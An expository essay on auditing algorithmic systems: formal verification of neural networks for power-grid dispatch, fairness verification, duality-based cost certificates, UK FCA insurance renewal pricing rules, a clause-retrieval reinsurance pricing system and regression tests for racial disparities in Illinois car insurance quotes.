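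In tests on six grids with between 300 and 30,000 buses (the junctions where plants, lines and customers connect), a network trained only to predict the solver's answers never met the most basic rule, that supply must equal demand. *Optimization Learning* corrects the network's answer by moving every plant by the same fraction of its spare capacity. If the network's answer is 55 MW from A and 40 MW from B, it is 5 MW short, and the plants have 5 and 40 MW to spare. Each plant adds a ninth of its spare capacity, giving 55.6 and 44.4 MW. With this repair in place during training, answers cost on average between 0.2 and 1.8 per cent more than the solver's. Networks without a guaranteed balance also made poor risk forecasts, because they predicted supply failures that the solver's answers did not contain.

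Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

### What random tests leave open

If the network's true violation rate is r, the chance that it breaks no limit on n randomly drawn demand patterns is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n, so n clean tests rule out rates above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.1 per cent. A grid that dispatches every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so at that rate it would break a limit about twice a week. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

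The tests also do not bound how large a violation can be, and they cover only the kinds of demand the tester sampled. A heatwave may produce demand patterns that were very rare in the sample.

Verification replaces the sample with a search over every permitted input. If g(x, f(x)) is the amount by which the network's answer f(x) exceeds a limit, the verifier looks for

ν = max g(x, f(x)) over all x in X,

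where X is a stated range, such as every load between 60 and 100 per cent of its normal maximum. If ν is zero or less, the network cannot break the limit anywhere in X, however unusual the input. Outside X the proof gives no protection.

### Searching for the worst input

The search is possible because the usual kind of network consists of simple arithmetic. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs h = max(0, z), a function called a ReLU. If z always lies between L and U, with L below zero and U above it, the unit is equivalent to

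h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U·b, h ≤ z − L(1 − b),

where b is either 0 or 1. Setting b = 1 forces h = z, and setting b = 0 forces h = 0. Writing out every unit this way turns the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with some whole-number variables, and a standard solver can then look for the input with the largest violation. The answer is exact, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Vidal and Ferry put the practical limit at a few thousand units.

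Bound propagation is faster but less precise. Suppose a tiny network sets a plant's output at

100 + 10·max(0, x) + 10·max(0, −x) megawatts,

where x is between −1 and 1 and the plant's capacity is 115 MW. The true maximum is 110. Adding up the largest value of each term gives 120, which proves nothing, because the two terms can never be large together. A method called CROWN does better by placing a straight line above each curve. On this range max(0, x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1, so the output cannot exceed 110.

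In larger networks the lines rarely fit so closely, and the computed ceiling may exceed the limit even though the network's output never does. The verifier must then report "unknown" or split the problem. In the example, treating positive and negative x separately would lower even the crude calculation's ceiling to 110, since one of the terms is zero in each half. Current verifiers compute bounds and split repeatedly until they find a proof or a real violation, or run out of time.

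A similar search can find the demand pattern on which a network wastes the most money. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, used networks whose answers already met demand and respected plant capacities. Their program chooses a demand pattern x and an alternative dispatch y to

maximise c(x, f(x)) − c(x, y), with y feasible for x,

where c is the cost, including penalties for overloaded lines. An earlier method placed a separate optimisation inside the program to make y the cheapest dispatch. That turns out to be unnecessary, because maximising the difference already pushes the cost of y as low as possible.

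Even with this simplification, solving time grew quickly. On a 118-bus grid, the solver always finished within a minute. On a 300-bus grid, it took about a minute when only local loads could vary, and almost three hours when the overall level of demand could also move by 5 per cent. At 10 per cent it had not finished after six hours, and on a 1,354-bus grid it never finished. For the widest range of demand on that grid, the largest excess cost found was about $579,000, while the proven upper limit was $236 million.

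The 300-bus results also show that a long search can miss a known bad case. With demand varying by up to 5 per cent, the worst excess cost was $651,163. The 10 per cent range includes all of those demand patterns, but a six-hour search of it found nothing worse than about $597,000. A quicker method may be enough for an auditor who only wants to find bad cases. Chen and colleagues also followed the slope of the excess cost uphill from many starting points. In one case this came within 0.4 per cent of the maximum in seven seconds, while the exact solver needed 166 seconds to establish that maximum.

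### Proven ceilings on grids of up to 793 buses

The dispatch problem above simplifies the physics. AC optimal power flow is a fuller version that includes voltages. Its equations multiply voltages by currents, which makes both solving and verification harder. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks for this problem on four grids and tried to prove a bound on how far the networks' outputs could violate each operating limit.

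They compared two designs. A "power network" outputs each plant's power and voltage settings, and a conventional program then computes the rest of the grid's state. This was 40 to 140 times as fast as solving the whole problem. A "voltage network" outputs the voltage at every bus, from which simple formulas give the power and line flows. It was 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast. A verifier can also bound the line flows with the voltage network, but not with the power network, because the conventional program reaches its answer by repeated trial.

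For each design, the researchers trained one network in the ordinary way and another with an added penalty on the upper bounds that CROWN computed for its violations. After training, they used a slower, more precise verifier. It can only check whether a violation can exceed a given size, so they repeatedly halved the range of possible sizes to narrow down the largest violation. If the verifier ran out of time, they kept the last upper bound it had proved.

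The table gives violations of the plants' active power limits, in a scaled unit that normally equals 100 MW on benchmark grids like these. "Tests" is the largest violation found in 5,000 random cases.

| Grid and design | Tests, ordinary training | Tests, penalised training | Ceiling, ordinary training | Ceiling, penalised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
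| 57 buses, voltage | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 118 buses, voltage | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 300 buses, voltage | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses, power | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |
| 793 buses, voltage | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

Giraud and colleagues summarise the improvement as one to two orders of magnitude. That is about right for the voltage networks, whose ceilings all fell by a factor of 10 or more. The power networks' ceilings for active power fell by factors of only 1.8 to 9.5, although their voltage ceilings fell much more.

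A lower ceiling does not necessarily mean better behaviour. The largest violations in the random tests hardly changed, and in three of the four voltage networks they rose. The ceiling of 3,820 units is about 29 times the total demand on the 793-bus grid, so it almost certainly reflects loose bounds rather than anything the network would do. The researchers attribute much of the excess to loose bounds and short time limits of 100 to 300 seconds. The added penalty seems to have made the networks easier to prove things about, which is useful to an auditor but does not in itself make them safer.

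Several problems remained. On the 793-bus grid, the ceiling for voltage violations fell from 53.0 to 0.35, which would still be a serious breach because normal voltage is about 1. Penalised training eliminated line overloads on the 57-bus grid but left a ceiling of 2.12 on the largest grid. Giraud and colleagues point out that an operator can clamp a plant's output to its limits, whereas voltages and line flows are consequences that nobody sets directly. But clamping can upset the balance between supply and demand.

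The voltage networks also failed to match demand at individual buses. On the largest grid, the network with penalised training matched active demand to 98.7 per cent overall but to only 84.9 per cent at the average bus, compared with 89.5 per cent after ordinary training. The overall figure was higher because surpluses at some buses cancelled shortages at others. Small voltage errors can cause large mismatches. On a line with very low resistance to alternating current, a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50 units.

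Narrowing the range of permitted demand helped distinguish real danger from loose bounds. As the range shrank towards a single demand pattern, almost all the power networks' ceilings fell close to zero. The voltage networks' ceilings stayed high because, according to the researchers, the formulas that turn voltages into power are hard to bound.

### Two copies of one network

With a small change, the same search can check individual fairness. The verifier puts two copies of the network into one program, gives them two people who must be similar, and looks for the largest difference between their outputs:

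δ_max = max |f(x′) − f(x″)| over all pairs with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε.

As before, d is the distance between two people, and ε is the largest distance that still counts as similar. If d ignores race and ε is zero, two similar people can differ only in race.

Suppose an insurer charges 400 + 30·max(0, s + m − 1) pounds, where s is 0 or 1 depending on the driver's sex and m is annual mileage in tens of thousands, from 0 to 2. The two copies of the formula share the same m but have different values of s. At zero mileage both drivers pay £400. The difference grows with mileage until it reaches £30 at 10,000 miles, then stays there. Tests on drivers with low mileage would find almost no difference, but the search finds the full £30. The copies must share m because otherwise the program would compare a driver with s = 1 who drives 20,000 miles with a driver with s = 0 who drives none, and report a difference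 of £60 that has little to do with fairness.

*Fairify* (2022) uses this two-copy method for yes-or-no decisions and lets a developer restrict the search to a target group, such as loan applicants who have at least a high-school education, work more than 50 hours a week and have sales jobs. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes such local guarantees, which apply to part of the input space, from global ones, which cover all of it. A local proof may be all a lender can obtain, but it should come with a description of the applicants it doesn't cover.

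In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) computed global guarantees on four standard datasets covering income, loan defaults, credit risk and crime. Their solver keeps an upper and a lower bound on the largest difference and narrows the gap as it runs. An auditor can therefore stop it early and still have a valid upper bound. The researchers stopped it after three minutes. The networks were small, with one to four layers of 8 to 64 units in the main experiments.

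Developers often try to make a model fair by deleting race or sex from its inputs, but that was not enough in these experiments. With ε at 0.25, the certified maximum difference in predicted probability exceeded 0.5 for every network. A real difference of that size would put two similar people on opposite sides of a 50 per cent threshold. The distance used here gives less weight to features correlated with race or sex, so two people can count as similar even if they differ in a feature that acts as a proxy.

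Benussi and colleagues also trained networks against the worst pair the solver could find for each training example. This reduced the certified difference by several orders of magnitude without lowering accuracy, but took about three hours per network.

A fairness check can also run while the model is in use. Vidal and Ferry describe a method by Mohammadi and colleagues that checks each applicant on arrival by searching for a counterpart who differs only in protected attributes but gets the opposite decision. If it finds one, it may flip the applicant's decision so that both would be treated alike. The search is much smaller because the applicant is already known and only the counterpart varies.

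### A certificate for each dispatch

Worst-case proofs may be a poor basis for deciding whether to use a network at all. In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) note that a network's dispatch can exceed the optimal cost by less than 1 per cent on average but by more than 100 per cent on its worst input. Rejecting the network because of that input would give up all the cases it handles well, so they check each answer and send the doubtful ones to a solver.

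The difficulty is that nobody knows how far an answer is from the best one without finding the best one. Duality theory gets around this by providing a lower limit on the cost of every possible answer. Choose any price λ per megawatt-hour. Because total output equals demand, the cost of any feasible dispatch can be rewritten as

Σᵢ cᵢ pᵢ = λD − Σᵢ (λ − cᵢ) pᵢ.

The last sum is the profit that the plants would make if they sold their output at λ. A plant with costs below λ makes the most profit by running at full capacity, and a plant with costs above λ does best by producing nothing. So every feasible dispatch costs at least

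λD − Σᵢ max(0, λ − cᵢ) Pᵢ.

This is weak duality. It holds for any λ, so a second neural network can guess the price without putting the guarantee at risk.

Suppose the first network splits demand evenly between plants A and B, at 50 MW each, which costs £3,500. The second network predicts a price of £49. At that price plant A could make a profit of at most 29 × 60 = £1,740 and plant B would not run, so no dispatch can cost less than 49 × 100 − 1,740 = £3,160. The even split is therefore at most 340 / 3,160 = 10.8 per cent too expensive. The check gives this limit without using the true figure, which is 9.4 per cent.

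A bad price prediction wastes time but does not let a bad answer through. At λ = 30 the lower limit is only £2,400, so even the best dispatch, at £3,200, would appear up to 33 per cent too expensive and go to the solver unnecessarily. At λ = 50 the limit is exactly £3,200. The even split would still fail a 1 per cent tolerance, so the solver would replace it with the best dispatch.

On a real grid, the second network also predicts a price for each line, and a formula fills in the remaining values so that the lower limit is always valid. The researchers trained both networks together to shrink the gap between the answer's cost and the lower limit. This training requires no solved examples, so neither network is an imitating model.

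They tested the system on 240,000 dispatch problems for each of three grids, or 10,000 scenarios for each hour of a day. The table shows the results for networks trained for a 1 per cent tolerance.

| Grid | Solver alone | Networks alone | Speed-up at 0.5% tolerance | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | 90.8 s | 0.03 s | 1.9 times | 1,783 times | 2,164 times |
| 2,869 buses | 199.7 s | 0.09 s | 50 times | 388 times | 1,799 times |
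| 9,241 buses | 711.2 s | 0.64 s | 64 times | 925 times | 1,113 times |

The speed-ups include the time for cases sent to the solver, so we can estimate how many there were. On the largest grid with a 1 per cent tolerance, the whole batch took about 0.77 seconds, of which the networks used 0.64. The remaining 0.13 seconds is about 0.02 per cent of the solver's usual time for the batch, which suggests that only around 40 of the 240,000 problems needed the solver, if they were of average difficulty. On the smallest grid with a 0.5 per cent tolerance, the speed-up was only 1.9, which implies that the solver did about half of the work.

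The operator therefore has to choose the tolerance before training. Networks trained simply to minimise the average gap were much faster at a tolerance of 0.5 per cent, with speed-ups of 82 to 168 times, but slower at 1 per cent. Training took between 28 and 70 minutes, so an operator could train a new pair when the tolerance changes.

The comparison was a fairly demanding test of the networks. Klamkin and colleagues ran the solver with a method up to 250 times as fast as a more common formulation, assumed that the solver's work divided perfectly among 24 processors, and left out the time it needed to set up each problem. The networks, however, ran on a powerful graphics processor.

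The certificate covers only cost. Line limits are soft in this problem, so a solution could slightly overload a line and still fall within the permitted 1 per cent. The penalty is high enough to keep such overloads small, but an auditor who cares about a particular line should also compare its flow with its limit. The certificate is also limited to the simplified, linear model of the grid. For the AC problem, the method needs a more permissive convex version of the equations to supply a valid lower bound, and that bound may stay well below the true optimum even when the price network is perfect.

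### From power stations to consumer prices

Some of these methods would work for an insurer or a retailer with little change. A verifier could search for the driver whose premium exceeds the £1,200 cap by the most, or use two copies of the model to find where a renewal quote exceeds a new-customer quote by the most. Vidal and Ferry note that mixed-integer programs can also encode models built from many decision trees. The auditor would have to specify which customers can exist, because otherwise the worst case might be an impossible one, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of driving experience.

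Limits on group averages are harder to prove because the averages depend on how many customers of each kind there are. FairSquare, a method that Vidal and Ferry describe, takes a mathematical model of the population and computes upper and lower bounds on the rate at which a decision system approves each group. The bounds are proven only for the modeled population, so the auditor still has to show that the real applicants resemble it.

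Certificates of near-optimality are less informative for pricing than for dispatch, because a seller's revenue depends on how customers respond to the price, which the seller has to estimate. A grid operator has the plants' stated costs, and demand over the next five minutes hardly depends on which plants run. Suppose a seller's demand model predicts 100 − p sales at a price of p pounds. The best price under that model is £50, with predicted revenue of £2,500, and a certificate could correctly show a gap of zero. If actual sales are 100 − 1.25p, a price of £50 brings in only £1,875, which is 6.25 per cent less than the £2,000 the seller could have earned at £40.

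This uncertainty affects only some checks. Checking a £50 price against a £60 cap doesn't depend on demand, but checking a rule about the average price customers actually pay does, because the price influences who buys.

A seller could reduce the problem by requiring a small gap under each of several plausible demand models. In the example, a price of £45 earns 1 per cent less than the best price under the first model and 1.6 per cent less under the second. The guarantee then holds if either model is right. An outside auditor would need the demand models and cost data to confirm the guarantee, and a firm may refuse to provide them unless a cryptographic proof can keep them secret. The seller would also need a fallback for when the gap is too large. A solver that uses the same mistaken demand model would certify the wrong price as optimal, so a fixed tariff or a human underwriter may be a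 better choice.

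## British insurance renewals: turning a legal rule into a test of each quote

For years, many UK home and motor insurers attracted customers with a low first price and then raised it at every renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat their customers, calls this price walking. Its *General insurance pricing practices market study* of September 2020 found that insurers used complex pricing techniques to identify people who were unlikely to switch and charged them more each year. The study estimated that banning price walking would save customers £3.7 billion over ten years, which the FCA corrected to £4.2 billion after finding an error in its code.

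The FCA published its final rules in May 2021, and they took effect on 1 January 2022. Its rulebook chapter *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing* forbids a renewal price "higher than the equivalent new business price". An insurer may still charge a loyal customer less than a new one. It may also raise a premium because the customer has become riskier, as long as a new customer with the same risk would pay at least as much.

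This is the pair rule introduced earlier, p_renewal ≤ E, where E is the equivalent new business price, which the audit layer has to construct.

### Building the comparison quote

Suppose a driver bought her policy three years ago through a price comparison website, and the insurer plans to renew it for £510. The audit layer starts by collecting her current details, including her age, address, mileage and claims. The insurer must also use whatever it has learned about her risk during the policy, such as data from a tracking device in the car, even though it would not know this about a real new customer.

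The layer then sets her years with the insurer to zero, sets the channel to the website she originally used, and runs the pricing model again. It gets £515. New customers from that website also receive a £25 shopping voucher from the insurer. The rule counts vouchers as equivalent to cash, so the layer subtracts it. In symbols,

E = f(x, c, t) − I − D,

where f is the pricing model, x the driver's risk details, c her original channel and t the day on which the insurer prepares the renewal notice. I is the value of any cash incentives she would qualify for as a new customer, and D is an allowance for discounts that new customers negotiate individually. With D at zero, E is £490 and the renewal price is £20 too high.

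The same quote passes if the insurer makes either of two mistakes in the comparison.

| Comparison | Model's price | Incentive | E | Renewal at £510 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original website, with voucher | £515 | £25 | £490 | Fails by £20 |
| Original website, voucher forgotten | £515 | £0 | £515 | Passes |
| Insurer's telephone line | £540 | £0 | £540 | Passes |

The pricing system would contain no sign of the forgotten voucher. The rule covers incentives that the insurer funds wholly or partly, including through payments to the website, and the details of who funded this one are probably in a marketing contract. If the website paid for the whole voucher itself, £515 would be the right comparison and the renewal would pass.

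The FCA's guidance treats each comparison website, chain of brokers or partnership scheme as a separate channel. If the customer's original channel has closed to new customers, or the insurer can no longer identify it, the comparison uses the channel that most of the insurer's new customers use. This could tempt an insurer to close its cheapest channel, so the chapter also warns against selective closures that exploit price differences.

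The date matters because insurers change their prices often. Suppose the insurer correctly renews the policy at £490 and cuts its new-customer prices by 5 per cent a week later. An auditor who runs the new model gets £489.25, or £464.25 after the £25 voucher, and wrongly reports a breach of £25.75. The insurer therefore has to keep old versions of the model and of its list of incentives. If the insurer replaces the whole renewal offer, the comparison moves to the day it prepares the revised notice, according to the FCA's Q&A on the rules, *General Insurance Pricing Practices*.

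A customer's quote may need more than one comparison. When an insurer sells home and motor cover as a package, the home price, the motor price and the total must each pass. An overcharge of £30 on the motor cover is still a breach even if the insurer takes £30 off the home cover. Add-ons such as legal cover need their own comparison, as does the interest rate for paying in instalments.

Bad data can also make the comparison wrong. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the breaches the FCA found were typically technical errors, and gives the example of a system fault that keeps a change in a customer's details out of the price calculation. Suppose the driver has moved to a safer area, but the renewal system still has her old address. A test that reads the same address will produce the same inflated price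 and pass the quote. The audit layer should take her details from the main policy record, for the same reason that it should not reuse the pricing team's constraint code.

The rule has no tolerance margin, so any error that raises a renewing customer's price above E is a breach, even a rounding error.

### Decisions that come before the code

"Equivalent" is the hardest word to encode because many details of a new sale have no counterpart at renewal. For example, a pricing model might use the number of days between the quote and the start of cover. Suppose new customers pay £480 if they buy three weeks ahead, £540 if they buy on the day, and £500 on average. The FCA lets firms choose how to fill in such missing information. An insurer that treated every renewal as a same-day purchase could charge £540 and pass every paired test, although hardly any new customer pays that much.

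Negotiated discounts raise a similar problem. Suppose a quarter of new telephone customers haggle and get £20 off. The insurer must "take account" of this, but it could set the formula's D to £20, assuming an equivalent customer would haggle, or to £5, the average discount across all new telephone customers. The chapter lets the insurer choose the method, but the insurer must be able to show that its choice serves customers' best interests and does not penalise loyalty.

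Incentives are easier because the chapter lists examples. Cashback, a free month and loyalty points all count, though a programmer still has to put a value on the points. Toys and a chance to win back the premium don't count, so the insurer can ignore a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning back a £500 premium, even though it is worth £5 on average.

If the insurer has stopped selling a product, there is no new customer to compare with. It must then look for a "close matched product" among those that it or its corporate group still sells, and adjust the price to reflect differences in cost "fairly and proportionately". If it finds no match, the paired test cannot run, and the insurer has to rely on a separate rule against systematic discrimination by tenure, the number of years a customer has held the policy.

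Programmers should not make these decisions alone. The FCA requires firms to record how they exercised any discretion or resolved any ambiguity. An auditor should read those records before the code, because the code may correctly implement a choice that the firm cannot justify.

### When every pair passes

The rule against systematic discrimination closes some of the gaps because it covers how the insurer calculates E. It would catch the insurer that treats every renewal as a same-day purchase. The chapter says a pricing model should not produce prices that are "systematically higher the longer a customer's tenure is", but it sets no number for "systematically", so the auditor has to choose a statistical test and a tolerance margin.

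Chan and colleagues, economists at the FCA, calculated margins as the price minus the expected cost of claims, divided by the price. A £500 policy with expected claims of £400 therefore has a margin of 20 per cent. They then estimated how much the margin rose with each year of tenure, after allowing for differences between customers and policies. A rising margin suggests price walking, but it can have an innocent explanation.

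Suppose an insurer makes £20 on each bargain hunter and £60 on each customer who chose it for its reputation, however long they stay. If new customers are split evenly between the two types, the insurer averages £40 each. Bargain hunters leave sooner, so after five years they might be a fifth of those remaining, and the average rises to £52 even though nobody has paid more than an equivalent new customer. Chan and colleagues report that this kind of pattern is not a breach, and that most firms with rising margins gave the regulator a satisfactory explanation.

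An auditor can test that explanation by checking whether margins rise with tenure within each type of customer. Even if they don't, the rule still lets insurers charge higher prices from the first year to people who rarely shop around, although it bars them from charging people more for having stayed.

### Signatures and evidence

An earlier version of the FCA's *ICOBS 6B.2 Setting renewal prices* required a senior manager or director to attest by 31 March each year that the firm had followed the rules throughout the previous calendar year. That person also had to be satisfied that the firm's prices did not discriminate against customers who had been with it longer.

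The FCA's *General insurance pricing attestation multi-firm review* (2022) covered 18 insurers and 48 intermediaries, which together accounted for more than 70 per cent of the market. The regulator asked them for the records behind their first attestations. Only 11 firms supplied records that met its expectations. Another 28 gave too little information to support the attestation. The remaining 27 described their controls clearly but gave no evidence that the controls worked or that anyone had checked the resulting prices for discrimination by tenure. Some firms simply asserted that their models did not distinguish between new and renewing customers.

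Firms that supplied poor evidence may still have priced correctly. The FCA interviewed the people who had signed for 15 of the firms and was generally satisfied that better records existed. It concluded that most firms had taken appropriate action. But a log of paired quotes showing both prices, the channel, the incentives and the model version would have directly addressed its main complaint.

Nine firms also disclosed possible breaches from the first three months that they had judged too minor to report, and the FCA agreed in every case. Frost, in *Revealed*, reports that the FCA contacted firms 24 times about possible breaches in the first six months.

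The FCA's *Data Decommissioning (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) abolished the annual attestation from 1 August 2025, a change the FCA had proposed to reduce the reporting burden. Firms must still keep their records and produce them on request, although the record-keeping rule still requires them to give copies to "the person responsible for the attestation". The FCA has also collected returns on prices by tenure, which allow it to look for suspicious patterns without relying on a firm's own account. The law firm HFW (2025) noted that the FCA planned to reconsider those returns in early 2026.

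### What happened to prices

Chan and colleagues collected about a tenth of the policies sold by 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers between 2019 and March 2024. The table shows average prices, not adjusted for inflation.

| Customers | 2019–2021 | 2022 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing | £437.48 | £460.19 |

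In home insurance, the price gap between existing and new customers fell from £95.38 to about £50, almost entirely because prices for new customers rose. An insurer can satisfy p_renewal ≤ E by raising E or by cutting prices for loyal customers, and the paired test does not distinguish between the two. Because of inflation, though, a steady price for existing customers was a cut in real terms.

In motor insurance, the gap widened in favour of existing customers, from £20.76 to £109.19. The researchers count this as a success because longer-standing customers are lower risks on average and had been paying too much for their level of risk. Similar average prices had hidden price walking, so an auditor who compared only the averages would have misread both periods. Margins still rose with tenure after 2022, but much less steeply.

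The rule applied to every insurer at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so the researchers compared groups of policies whose margins had risen steeply with tenure before 2022 with groups whose margins had barely risen. If the rule reduced prices, they should have fallen more in the first set of groups than in the second. On this basis, the rule lowered motor prices by an average of £6.63 per policy. The central estimate of the saving is £1.6 billion over ten years, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had predicted £2.5 billion. For home insurance, the researchers found no statistically significant effect on prices.

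Compliance may have cost more than the regulator expected. Large firms reported ongoing costs averaging £1.2 million, against a forecast of £0.7 million, and small firms reported £0.8 million, against a forecast of £0.3 million. Only nine home insurers and six motor insurers volunteered figures, and those with high costs may have been more likely to respond.

### Who answers for an AI pricing model

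The renewal rule applies to the firm that sets the price, whatever software it uses. On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement drawn partly from its supervision of firms. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes it as help in applying existing rules, consistent with the regulator's long-standing refusal to write separate rules for AI. The FCA's collection covers governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the Consumer Duty, a general obligation to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

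The FCA's earlier Mills Review of AI left unchanged the regime that makes senior managers personally responsible, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) highlights the risk of depending too heavily on suppliers. An insurer that rents its pricing model should therefore make sure its contract lets it submit hypothetical customers and rerun old versions of the model. Otherwise it cannot calculate E, though it must still comply with the rule.

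Enforcement may become stricter. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect action after the regulator found failings at more than 200 financial firms.

### Many clauses at once

A renewal audit always starts from the same rule, but in reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, the rules depend on the place, the type of contract and the risk. In *ClauseLens*, Dong and Finlay (2025) built a pricing system that looks up the rules for each request and chooses terms such as the quota share, the fraction of premiums and claims that the reinsurer takes on.

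ClauseLens searches a library of 6,600 clauses for those closest in meaning to the request. About half the library comes from commercial contracts, and most of the rest from solvency and accounting rules. Dong and Finlay wrote 900 artificial clauses to stand in for firms' internal policies. The system feeds the retrieved clauses into the pricing model along with the details of the request, and uses them to block forbidden choices. In one of their examples, Florida law limits quota shares to 70 per cent, so the system removes every higher share before the model chooses.

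The model learns by trial and error in a simulator, where a penalty discourages breaches that get past the block. After each batch of quotes, training adjusts the weight λ of the penalty for each type of breach:

λ_new = max(0, λ + η(d − ε)).

Here d is the share of quotes with that breach, ε is the tolerance margin and η, set to 2, controls the speed of adjustment. With a margin of 5 per cent, a breach rate of 9 per cent raises λ by 0.08, and a rate of 4 per cent lowers it by 0.02. Once breaches fall below the margin, the penalty shrinks and training does little to reduce them further. Tolerating one breach in twenty may suit a firm's internal target, but a statutory cap does not usually permit it.

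Dong and Finlay tested four systems on 5,000 simulated requests.

| System | Average return | Average return in the worst tenth of cases | Quotes in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | 4.7 | −8.4 | 17.2% |
| Learned, without clauses | 5.3 | −6.8 | 9.4% |
| Learned, with clauses | 5.2 | −5.1 | 5.7% |
| Learned, with clauses and written explanations | 5.1 | −4.9 | 4.6% |

Breaches reportedly fell by 51 per cent, from 9.4 to 4.6 per cent. The clauses alone account for a fall of 39 per cent, to 5.7 per cent. The rest appeared with the addition of a module that writes an explanation of each quote. This module has no described role in choosing the terms, so it is unclear why it would reduce breaches, and the difference may come from variation between training runs. The simulator modelled hurricane losses, and the insurers in it did not react to the prices they were offered, so results in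 a real market could differ.

A block on forbidden choices works only if the search finds the right clause and the system interprets it correctly. Dong and Finlay found that 70 per cent of the remaining breaches involved clauses that overlapped or only partly applied. Across 500 scenarios, the search found 91.1 per cent of the clauses that experts had judged relevant. If a contract depends on five clauses and the misses are independent, the search will find all five only 63 per cent of the time. About one in eight of the clauses it returned was irrelevant, and 7.4 per cent did not match the client's legal regime.

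The written explanations would not reveal that the search had missed a clause. Dong and Finlay found that 88.2 per cent of them followed logically from the retrieved clauses, but did not test whether those were the right clauses. If the search misses the Florida cap, the system could offer an 80 per cent quota share and justify it with an accurate reference to a solvency rule. Further training of the pricing model would not correct the search, which the researchers kept fixed, so the search would probably miss the same clause on every similar request.

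The experts checked the search for the experiment, but nobody checks it for each new quote. Dong and Finlay suggest adding review by compliance officers in future work. An audit layer could make that review manageable by using a separate list, written by lawyers, of the kinds of clause required for each place and type of contract. If the search returned no cap for a Florida quota-share request, the layer would withhold the quote and send it to a person. The lawyers would have to update both the list and the library whenever the law changed, because a search can return last year's cap and still look successful.

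## Illinois car insurance: testing quoted prices for racial disparities

In 2017, ProPublica and Consumer Reports reported that car insurers charged more in minority neighbourhoods than in white neighbourhoods with the same risk. Huang and Hooker re-analysed the Illinois data in May 2026 to show how a regulator could test prices for racial disparities.

The data contain 31,382 quotes, one from each of 34 insurers in each of 923 zip codes. Every quote is the annual liability premium for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. Only her address changes. She has no recorded race, so the protected attribute, A, describes the zip code instead. A is 1 in the 104 zip codes where at least half of the residents are not white, and 0 elsewhere.

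### The gap left after risk

The average quote was $482 in the minority zip codes and $356 in the others, a difference of 35.5 per cent. Some of this could reflect the cost of claims, since state figures put insurers' losses per vehicle 11.6 per cent higher in the minority zip codes. If premiums rose in proportion to losses, the average quote there would have been about $397, which leaves $85 of the $126 difference unexplained.

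Conditional demographic parity, defined earlier, allows prices to differ between groups only as far as legitimate risk factors explain. Huang and Hooker test it with a separate regression for each insurer:

log P = μ + βA + γ log(Risk) + ψ Chicago + r.

P is the quote, Risk is the state's figure for losses per vehicle, and Chicago is 1 for zip codes in the city and 0 elsewhere. The residual r is the part of the quote that the other terms don't explain, and the regression fits μ, β, γ and ψ by minimizing the sum of squared residuals. Because the quote is in logarithms, e^β is the ratio of quotes in minority zip codes to quotes in other zip codes with the same risk. A β of 0.09 means that quotes in minority zip codes are about 9 per cent higher.

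All 34 insurers had a positive β. The ratios ranged from 1.09 at Garrison to 1.43 at Metropolitan Property and Casualty. Huang and Hooker convert these into gaps of $34 to $158 a year by applying each insurer's percentage gap to $370, the average premium across all the insurers. An insurer with a higher average premium would have a larger dollar gap than they report.

The regression also assumes that an insurer's percentage gap is the same at every level of risk. If an insurer overcharges minority areas only where losses are high, β will average the gap in those areas with the lack of one elsewhere. Huang and Hooker recommend rerunning a failed test within bands of risk and within regions to check for this.

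### Standard errors when the price is fixed

Pricing models are usually deterministic, so the same teacher at the same address gets the same quote every time. The usual formula for the standard error of the estimate of β instead assumes that every observation contains random noise. In an audit of a deterministic model, the residuals come from features of the insurer's pricing formula that the auditor's simple regression leaves out, such as surcharges for particular territories. The only randomness comes from the auditor's choice of profiles to submit.

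The usual formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

V = σ̂² (XᵀX)⁻¹.

X is a table of the auditor's variables with one row for each quote, and σ̂² is the average squared residual. The formula applies that one average to every row. If residuals are larger in minority zip codes, β is less certain than the formula implies, because it depends heavily on only 104 of them. The corrected version uses each row's own residual:

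V = (XᵀX)⁻¹ [Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ rᵢ² / (1 − hᵢ)²] (XᵀX)⁻¹.

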